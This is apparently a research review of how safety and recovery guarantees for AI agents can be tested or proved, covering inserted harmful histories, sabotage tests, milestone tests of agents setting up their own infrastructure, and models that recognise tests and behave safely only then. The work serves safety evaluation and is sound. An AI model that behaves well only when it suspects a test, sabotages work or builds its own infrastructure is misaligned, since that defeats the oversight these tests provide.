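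Stopping an answer is also a limited form of recovery. Some harmful text may already have reached the user, and a short command to delete a folder could run between two checks. Zhang and colleagues suggest checking just before each action an agent takes. That would keep commands from running unchecked, but the agent would still need a fallback policy to repair earlier damage. The probe also needs the model's internal numbers, which companies that sell access to their models often don't provide.

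### What a recent system card reports

These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June 2026, gives some evidence about a newer model, from a test in which another AI model inserted complete harmful turns into the conversation as if Sonnet 5 had written them. Sonnet 5 was slightly more likely than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, to behave badly afterwards, although Anthropic describes the rate as low in absolute terms.

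The experiments by Qi and Zhang and their colleagues were harder in one respect, because the model had to continue from the middle of its own unfinished answer. Anthropic considers this technique more powerful and has generally not offered it to outside users for Claude Opus 4.6 and later models. The restriction makes some states unreachable but doesn't change how a model would behave in them, and a model can still begin a harmful answer by itself.

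Sonnet 5 was better than Sonnet 4.6 at disclosing its bad actions from earlier in a session, which matters to an operator repairing the damage. Anthropic scores these behaviours on a scale that is useful mainly for comparing models, so the results don't give a probability of failure after a harmful start. Sonnet 5's scores may also be too favourable, because it remarked that it might be in a test in about 6% of the audit's transcripts. One of those transcripts had an inserted history of an AI out of control. Sonnet 5 is less capable than Anthropic's Opus and Mythos models, and its results may not carry over to them or to other companies' models.

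### A safety budget for each answer

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) offer a proof in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*. Their method, InferenceGuard, applies the remaining-budget approach of Sauté RL to language models, including its infinite penalty for running out of budget. Each answer starts with a safety budget (10 in the experiments), and a cost model scores the harm in the text as the language model writes it.

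The theorem extends the result for Sauté RL: the best policy stays within budget with probability one, or "almost surely", if its expected cost is finite. The proof relies on several conditions:

- Harm scores are never negative, so harmless text can't earn back budget that harmful text has used.
- Some policy can answer the prompt within the budget.
- The system actually finds the best policy.

The second condition is easy for a chatbot to meet because it can usually refuse, but much harder for an agent in a situation where refusing is unsafe.

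InferenceGuard can only approximate the third condition. It generates several possible continuations, keeps the most promising and repeats until the answer is complete. A small neural network predicts whether each continuation will finish within budget. This prediction matters because a method that chooses one token at a time gets no signal from the budget until it has run out, much like a driving monitor that checks only the next step.

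On a standard set of test prompts, InferenceGuard kept 91.04% of answers within budget for Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and 100% for Beaver-7B, which did. If the theorem's conditions held, both figures would be 100%. One likely reason for Alpaca-7B's shortfall is that the method can choose only among the continuations it samples. If 1% of a model's continuations were safe and the method sampled 100, all of them would be unsafe 37% of the time.

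"Safe" here also means within budget according to the cost model. An answer can contain some harm and still pass, and harm that the cost model misses doesn't count.

Under the theorem's assumptions, zero risk from the start implies zero risk from every state that the policy reaches with positive probability, so the ideal version of InferenceGuard would be safe throughout its own answers. But if a perturbation, such as an inserted harmful opening, has already used up the budget, every possible continuation has the same infinite penalty, and the method doesn't favor a refusal over further harm. Ji and colleagues leave open whether their guarantee can cover deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. To protect against further harm after such an opening, an operator could give the model a fresh budget for the rest of the answer, but the total harm could then exceed the original limit.

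## What testing and proof can verify for each guarantee

If a coding agent completes thousands of tasks without causing harm, that is good evidence for a guarantee from the start. But only a few dozen of those tasks may have included an error, so the results are much weaker evidence about what the agent does after one. A guarantee from every reachable state is even harder to support, because testers can't try every state.

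### Clean runs from the start

Suppose an agent causes harm in each run with probability p, independently of its other runs. The chance that n runs are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001 and n = 2,995, this is just under 5%. A tester who sees no failures in 2,995 runs can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that the risk is below 0.001. For other limits, the number of clean runs must be at least

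ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

or roughly 3/p when p is small. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the numbers in the middle column below. A single failure raises them by more than half.

| Limit on the risk | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 46 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

An agent can easily fail this test even if its risk is below the limit. With a true risk of 0.0005, half the limit, it would complete 2,995 runs without a failure only 22% of the time.

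Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks instead how much a clean result should change a tester's mind. If the tester is unsure whether a model's harm rate is 1% or 0.5%, 520 prompts that produce no harm lower the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 14. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.3. The test becomes impractical for very rare harms. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that a one-in-a-billion failure could still happen often if a billion people run agents continuously, and ruling out that rate would take about three billion clean runs.

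These calculations assume that the runs are independent. If a tester runs 100 prompts 30 times each, and harm depends almost entirely on the prompt, the 3,000 runs provide little more evidence than 100 would. The bound is then about 0.03 instead of 0.001. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a shared setup or operator can also make robot trials dependent. The calculations also assume that the grader catches every failure. If it misses half of them, the bound doubles.

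Finally, the runs must start in the conditions that the agent will meet in use. Suppose that messy repositories make up 1% of test tasks but 20% of real ones, and that no other starting condition is more common in use than in the test. Then

P(failure | μ′, π) ≤ w · P(failure | μ, π)

where μ is the distribution of starting states in the test, μ′ is the distribution in use, and w is the largest ratio between them, here 20. A bound of 0.001 in the test becomes 0.02 in use. If some starting conditions never appear in the test, no value of w works. If 5% of real tasks start in such conditions, the agent could fail in all of them and still pass.

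### Restarting after an error

In the repair-or-carry-on example, the agent enters the error state E in 1% of tasks. To bound the risk in E at 0.1, the tester needs 29 visits to E without a failure, which takes 2,900 ordinary tasks on average. If the tester can save the complete state just after an error and restart the agent from there, 29 runs are enough.

An agent that always repairs has a risk of exactly 0.1 in E, so it has only a 5% chance of 29 clean runs and would usually fail this test. To find out whether an agent repairs or carries on, a tester should allow some failures. In 20 restarts, an agent that repairs has a 99% chance of failing at most five times, while one that carries on has a 2% chance.

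Restarts measure the risk in E but not how often the agent gets there, so the tester has to multiply by the error rate to estimate the risk from the start. *Multilevel splitting* extends this idea to several stages by estimating the chance of getting from each stage to the next and multiplying the results.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines how much such tests can establish about a dangerous task with several milestones, such as an agent setting up its own infrastructure. Testers start the agent from a prepared state before each milestone. Completing the whole task counts as the failure.

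In a test published in 2024, two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. With 97.5% confidence, this record supports a 1% limit on the overall risk for up to 185 attempts if a failed attempt sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 attempts if the agent keeps every milestone it has passed. An agent that saves its files and notes between attempts is closer to the second case.

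Both figures depend on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the *transport assumption*. In real use, the chance of passing a milestone must never exceed the chance measured from the prepared state, whatever has happened before. The tests don't verify this assumption, and it isn't enough for it to hold on average. Suppose that 10% of runs have a hidden advantage, such as a leaked password, that gets the agent past both of two milestones, and that no other run passes either. Each milestone has a pass rate of 0.1 when tested separately. Multiplying these rates gives a combined risk of 0.01, but the true risk is 0.1.

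Restarts in E have the same weakness. If the tester's saved states all have a recent backup, but real errors tend to happen when backups are old, the measured risk will be too low.

### Creating errors and searching for rare ones

In *fault injection*, the tester causes an error instead of waiting for one. *UndoBench* (2026) removes the confirmation that a tool normally sends after making a change, so the agent can't tell whether the change happened. Across 2,880 pairs of trials, agents succeeded in 83.5% without the fault and 39.0% with it. They recovered in 46.7% of the tasks they could do without the fault. This is the better measure of recovery because it leaves out tasks they couldn't do anyway.

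Injected faults cover only the problems the tester thought of, and they are often easier to notice than an agent's own mistakes. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) gives the example of an agent that turns on roaming for the wrong phone line and receives a message that the change succeeded.

Rare-event sampling finds more of the model's own failures without running every task to the end. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) periodically shift their sampling budget towards unfinished texts that seem more likely to end in failure. The original model generates all the text, and each text has a weight so that extra copies of those likely to fail don't inflate the estimated failure rate.

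*Importance sampling* instead uses an altered model that fails more often. If a harmful answer has probability 0.001 under the original model and 0.1 under the altered one, each occurrence counts as one hundredth of a failure. The method can miss failures that the original model produces but the altered one almost never does. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* explains that when a few of these failures do appear, their enormous weights make the estimate unstable. A low estimate is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the same number of failure-free runs of the original model.

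### Searching and sampling many states

If a claim allows no risk from any state in R, one failure from any of those states refutes it. Adversarial search, in which people or programs look for the worst states, is a good way to test the claim. But a search that finds no failures doesn't prove the claim, because it may have missed a bad state.

The strength of evidence from a failed search depends on how often the search succeeds against unsafe models and against safe ones. In an example by Kaur, a search finds harm in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed search is then about as strong evidence that a model is safe as 4,400 clean prompts are that its harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. If the search succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models, its failure provides no evidence. Testers can estimate these rates by planting known faults and checking how often the search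 finds them, though real faults may be harder to find.

A claim that allows some risk is harder to refute. If the claim limits the risk in each state to 0.1, a single failure doesn't refute it. Suppose a tester runs 20 trials from each of 1,000 states, and the risk is exactly 0.1 in all of them. About 11 states will still produce six or more failures by chance. The tester should therefore rerun the worst states and count only the new results.

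*Scenario methods* draw states at random and bound the share of bad ones. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, start with a set of states that a neural network has judged safe. They sample N states from it, simulate the controller from each and count the k that end in failure. If

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β

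then, with confidence 1 − β, at most a share ε of the set is unsafe. C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i states out of N. For k = 0 and β = 0.05, this is the formula for clean runs again, so 2,995 clean samples show that at most 0.1% of the states are unsafe.

Lin and Bansal tested the method on three simulated cars that had to avoid one another. The state has nine dimensions, since each car has two position coordinates and a heading. When they accepted a few failures in the sample, the volume of the set covered by the guarantee rose from 0.56 to 0.81, while the share of that set guaranteed to be safe fell from 99.999% to 99.974%.

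*Conformal prediction* measures a predictor's errors on a sample of cases, then adds a margin large enough to cover a new case with a chosen probability. Lin and Bansal prove that its common "split" form reduces to a scenario method. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) also finds that versions of the two methods produce the same estimate of the reachable set when their settings match.

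Neither method covers every state. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) notes that a conformal set can contain a new sample with the stated probability and still be far from the full reachable set. The bound also depends on how the tester samples the states. If only 0.1% of the sampled states are bad, but a common error always leads to one of them, the agent will reach bad states much more often than the bound suggests.

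Lin and Bansal's cars move deterministically, so one simulation is enough to classify a state as safe or unsafe. When outcomes are random, one failure-free run from each of 2,995 sampled states only bounds the average risk across all states at 0.001. By Markov's inequality, at most 1% of all states can then have a risk of 0.1 or more.

### Certificates that cover a whole set

A *certificate* is a function that proves a bound for many states at once. For random systems, a common type is a supermartingale certificate, a function B that satisfies three conditions:

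- B(s) is at least 0 in every state.
- B(s) is at least 1 in every failure state.
- In every other state, the expected value of B after the next step is at most B(s).

Ville's inequality then implies that the risk from every state s is at most B(s). For a coding agent that always repairs, B can be 0.001 in the normal state N, 0.1 in E, 1 after a failure and 0 after a safe finish. The expected value of B one step after N is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, and one step after E is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so all three conditions hold.

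The proof depends on the assumed error rate and repair risk. If errors occur in 20% of tasks instead of 1%, the expected value of B after N is 0.02 and the certificate fails at N, although the bound in E still holds. The designer can cover every error rate up to 20% by setting B(N) to 0.02.

Some certificates also prove that the system reaches a goal. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains a neural network to act as a *reach-avoid certificate*, which guarantees a probability of at least 1 − 1/β that the system reaches its goal without entering an unsafe state. For β = 1,000, the risk of missing the goal or entering an unsafe state is at most 0.001. *VeRecycle* (2025) defines this type of guarantee for every starting state in a chosen set and studies how to reuse certificates after the system's dynamics change. A state the system reaches later may lie outside that set and have a higher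 risk.

For systems without randomness, designers can use a control barrier function, which is zero or more inside the certified set. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, check two conditions:

- B(x) is negative in every state outside the safe set.
- In every state where B(x) is at least 0, some permitted action keeps the rate of change of B at or above −α(B(x)), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0.

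The second condition lets B fall while it is well above zero, but not once it reaches zero.

When B is a neural network, the computer has to check these conditions over infinitely many states. Vertovec and colleagues divide the state space into small regions and calculate upper and lower bounds on B and its slope in each one. If even the worst values within these bounds satisfy the conditions, so does every state in the region. If the bounds are too loose to tell, the program divides the region further.

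The size of the network and the number of dimensions in the system's state limit what a computer can check. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) compares its method with an earlier one on seven neural certificates for Arch3, a system with just two dimensions. The earlier method could verify only five. A language-model agent's state includes files, memory and a long text, so a full certificate of this kind is far from feasible for it.

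A designer can prove that a permission system blocks certain commands, such as deleting the last backup, whatever the model requests. The proof needs an accurate description of the permission system but no assumptions about how the model behaves.

### Measuring recovery

An agent's *recovery rate* is the share of its runs from an error state that return to a safe condition. Before measuring it, the tester should establish which errors the agent could have repaired. *Time to return* is the number of steps between the error and the recovery. Averaging this time over successful recoveries would overrate an agent that recovers quickly but rarely, so reporting how many runs recover within a fixed number of steps is better.

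*AgentRoboCritic* (2026), a test of AI agents that control robots, measures how often the agents recover from failed actions. On one set of tasks, they recovered from 41% of failures within ten actions and 57% by the end of the run. On another, the figures were 25% and 63%. The agents did better on the first set if delay is dangerous, but better on the second if only the final outcome matters.

A *final-state check* compares files, accounts and other records at the end of the run with what they should contain. Dokme and colleagues show that task success can't replace this check. In one of their test environments, the original error remained in 40 of 84 runs that completed the task, and some of these runs left a duplicate payment in place. In another environment, agents with repair guidance corrected the error in 84 runs but later undid the repair in 13 of them.

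### Benchmarks that start after a failure

Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) describes a test in which models take over after another agent has failed. Letta, which builds software for long-running agents, collected GPT-4o mini's failed attempts at tasks in a computer terminal and had five stronger models continue from them. The stronger models averaged 11.2%, compared with 26.3% when they started fresh on the original benchmark. The drop may partly reflect harder tasks, since Recovery-Bench includes only those that GPT-4o mini failed.

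The rankings also changed between clean starts and recovery. Claude 4 Sonnet had the best score from a clean start, 34.8%, but came third in recovery, while GPT-5 scored 20.2% from a clean start and came first in recovery. The files left by the failed attempt alone lowered performance. Adding a summary of the earlier actions lowered it further, and the full history lowered it most.

Dokme and colleagues used more recent models and errors that agents had made themselves. They saved 129 states just after an error and restarted 12 models from them, in 5,760 runs. For a *complete recovery*, the agent had to correct the error, leave other protected data intact, finish the task and, if there was a user, tell them about the error. The models worked either without help or with increasing amounts of information, up to a repair plan.

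| Model | Corrected, no help | Complete recovery, no help | Corrected, with a plan | Complete recovery, with a plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 21% | 16% | 43% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 0% | 19% | 5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3% | 3% | 16% | 12% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1% | 1% | 14% | 3% |

The two GPT models worked in only two of the three environments, so their rates aren't directly comparable with those of the other models. Telling most models that they had made an error, or even where, made little difference. They mainly needed to know how to repair it.

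Of these 129 errors, the researchers demonstrated a working fix for 57 and proved that 15 had none. The other 57 remained uncertain. GPT-6.1-sol attempted 37 of the errors with a known fix and recovered completely from 54% of them when it had a plan. The researchers also examined 30 runs step by step and could pinpoint when repair became impossible in nine. In all nine, the mistaken action itself made repair impossible, so no recovery policy could have helped.

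A benchmark can also produce stable results that mean very little. In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) restarted three GPT-5.6 models from 12 failed states and compared three responses: retrying, checking the result and handing over to another agent. For one model, separate runs agreed on the best response 85.4% of the time, but the chosen responses succeeded only 1.4% of the time. The runs agreed because all the responses failed and so tied for best. The low success rate doesn't fairly measure the models' ability either, because the models failed to follow the test's protocol in 487 of the 864 runs.

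### With and without recovery

A recovery rate doesn't show whether the recovery step helped, because some runs would have succeeded without it. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares two runs of each task from the same state, one with a recovery step and one without. The agent, based on Qwen3-14B, did simulated household tasks. In some runs, the researchers replaced its latest observation with an outdated one. In the recovery step, the agent looked at its surroundings again.

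They counted a *rescue* when this turned a failure into a success and a *harm* when it turned a success into a failure. Harm here means only a failed household task.

| Observation | Tasks | Rescues | Harms | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 106 | 2 | 6 | −3.8 points |
| Outdated | 106 | 17 | 10 | +6.6 points |

Both changes are small enough to be due to chance, but the counts show that recovery can disrupt a run that was going well. If only 1% of observations were outdated, these rates imply that always looking again would lower the success rate by about 3.7 points.

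Xiao and colleagues then trained a program to decide when to look again, based on its predictions of what would happen with and without another look. On 75 new tasks, each run under four conditions, the program raised the success rate from 70.33% to 73.33%, rescuing 11 runs and causing two to fail. It never looked again when the observation was correct. A simpler program that looked again whenever something seemed wrong raised the rate by 1.67 points, and the difference between the two programs could be due to chance.

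Testers could use the same design for safety by comparing harmful outcomes instead of finished tasks. For example, they could find out whether stopping a coding agent in E prevents more damage than it causes.

### Inserted histories and the model's own

Most of these tests give a model a history it didn't produce. Recovery-Bench uses GPT-4o mini's failures, *SecondChance* uses errors from ten open-weight models, and UK AISI had a separate model write its sabotage records. This is appropriate when the claim is about handovers between models.

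Such tests give less clear evidence about a model's own errors. If a model's next output depends only on its weights and the text in its context, it responds the same way to a given text whoever wrote it. But a test fails to represent the model's own errors when the inserted text differs from anything the model would write, or when the tester leaves out part of the state, such as private reasoning or stored memory. An inserted history can also contain a plan that the model would almost never form. The test then measures the risk in a state that adds almost nothing to the risk from the start. That state matters for a guarantee from every reachable state only if R includes it.

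Testers can get closer by collecting errors from ordinary runs of the same model, saving the complete state after each error and restarting from there. When errors are rare, a method like the one Liu and colleagues use can help find them, because the model still writes all the text itself. The resumed Mythos 5 incident came fairly close to such a restart for Mythos 5, since Järviniemi and colleagues started from a summary of its own run. For the other models, it tested what they do when they inherit another model's attack.

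The tester can also directly compare how often the model fails when restarted from its own errors and when restarted from similar errors by other models. If the rates are close, most later tests can use inserted histories, which take fewer resources to produce.

### When the model recognises a test

Suppose a model recognises 90% of its tests and always behaves safely in them. Only about 300 of 2,995 clean runs show how it behaves in real use, so the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.01 instead of 0.001. If it recognises every test, no number of clean runs is enough. Kaur adds that combining different kinds of test doesn't solve the problem if the model adopts one strategy for all the tests it recognises. This is a practical concern, because all four Claude models in UK AISI's sabotage tests could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked.

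Restarts and inserted histories can make the model more likely to recognize that it is being tested, because the tester has to simulate files, people and replies that fit the earlier events. Xiao and colleagues' paired design cancels out part of this effect, since both runs contain the same clues. The result can still be wrong if the model recovers more carefully when it suspects a test.

Even if a model recognizes that it is being tested, a failure found by adversarial search still shows that it can behave badly in that state, though perhaps only when it suspects a test. With scenario methods, if every state sampled for a language model contains signs of a test, the bound doesn't cover states without them.

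If a proof about a permission system allows for the model requesting any command, it holds whichever commands the model requests. A certificate that relies on a measured error rate or repair rate is only as reliable as the tests used to measure that rate.

The table matches each claim with the evidence that suits it.

| Guarantee | Suitable evidence | What the evidence cannot show |
|---|---|---|
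| Low risk from the start | Independent runs from the distribution of real tasks | The risk after a rare error, or when starting conditions change |
| Low risk after a particular error | Restarts from saved errors by the same model, plus fault injection | How often the error occurs, or what follows errors outside the test |
| Low risk from most states in a set | Scenario or conformal bounds on randomly drawn states | Which states are bad, or how often the agent enters them |
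| Low risk from every state in a set | Adversarial search to refute the claim, a checked certificate to prove it | Whether the real system matches the model used in the proof |
| Return to a safe condition after an error | Recovery rate, time to return and final-state checks, with and without the recovery step | Harm outside the records that the tester checks, or recovery from untested errors |
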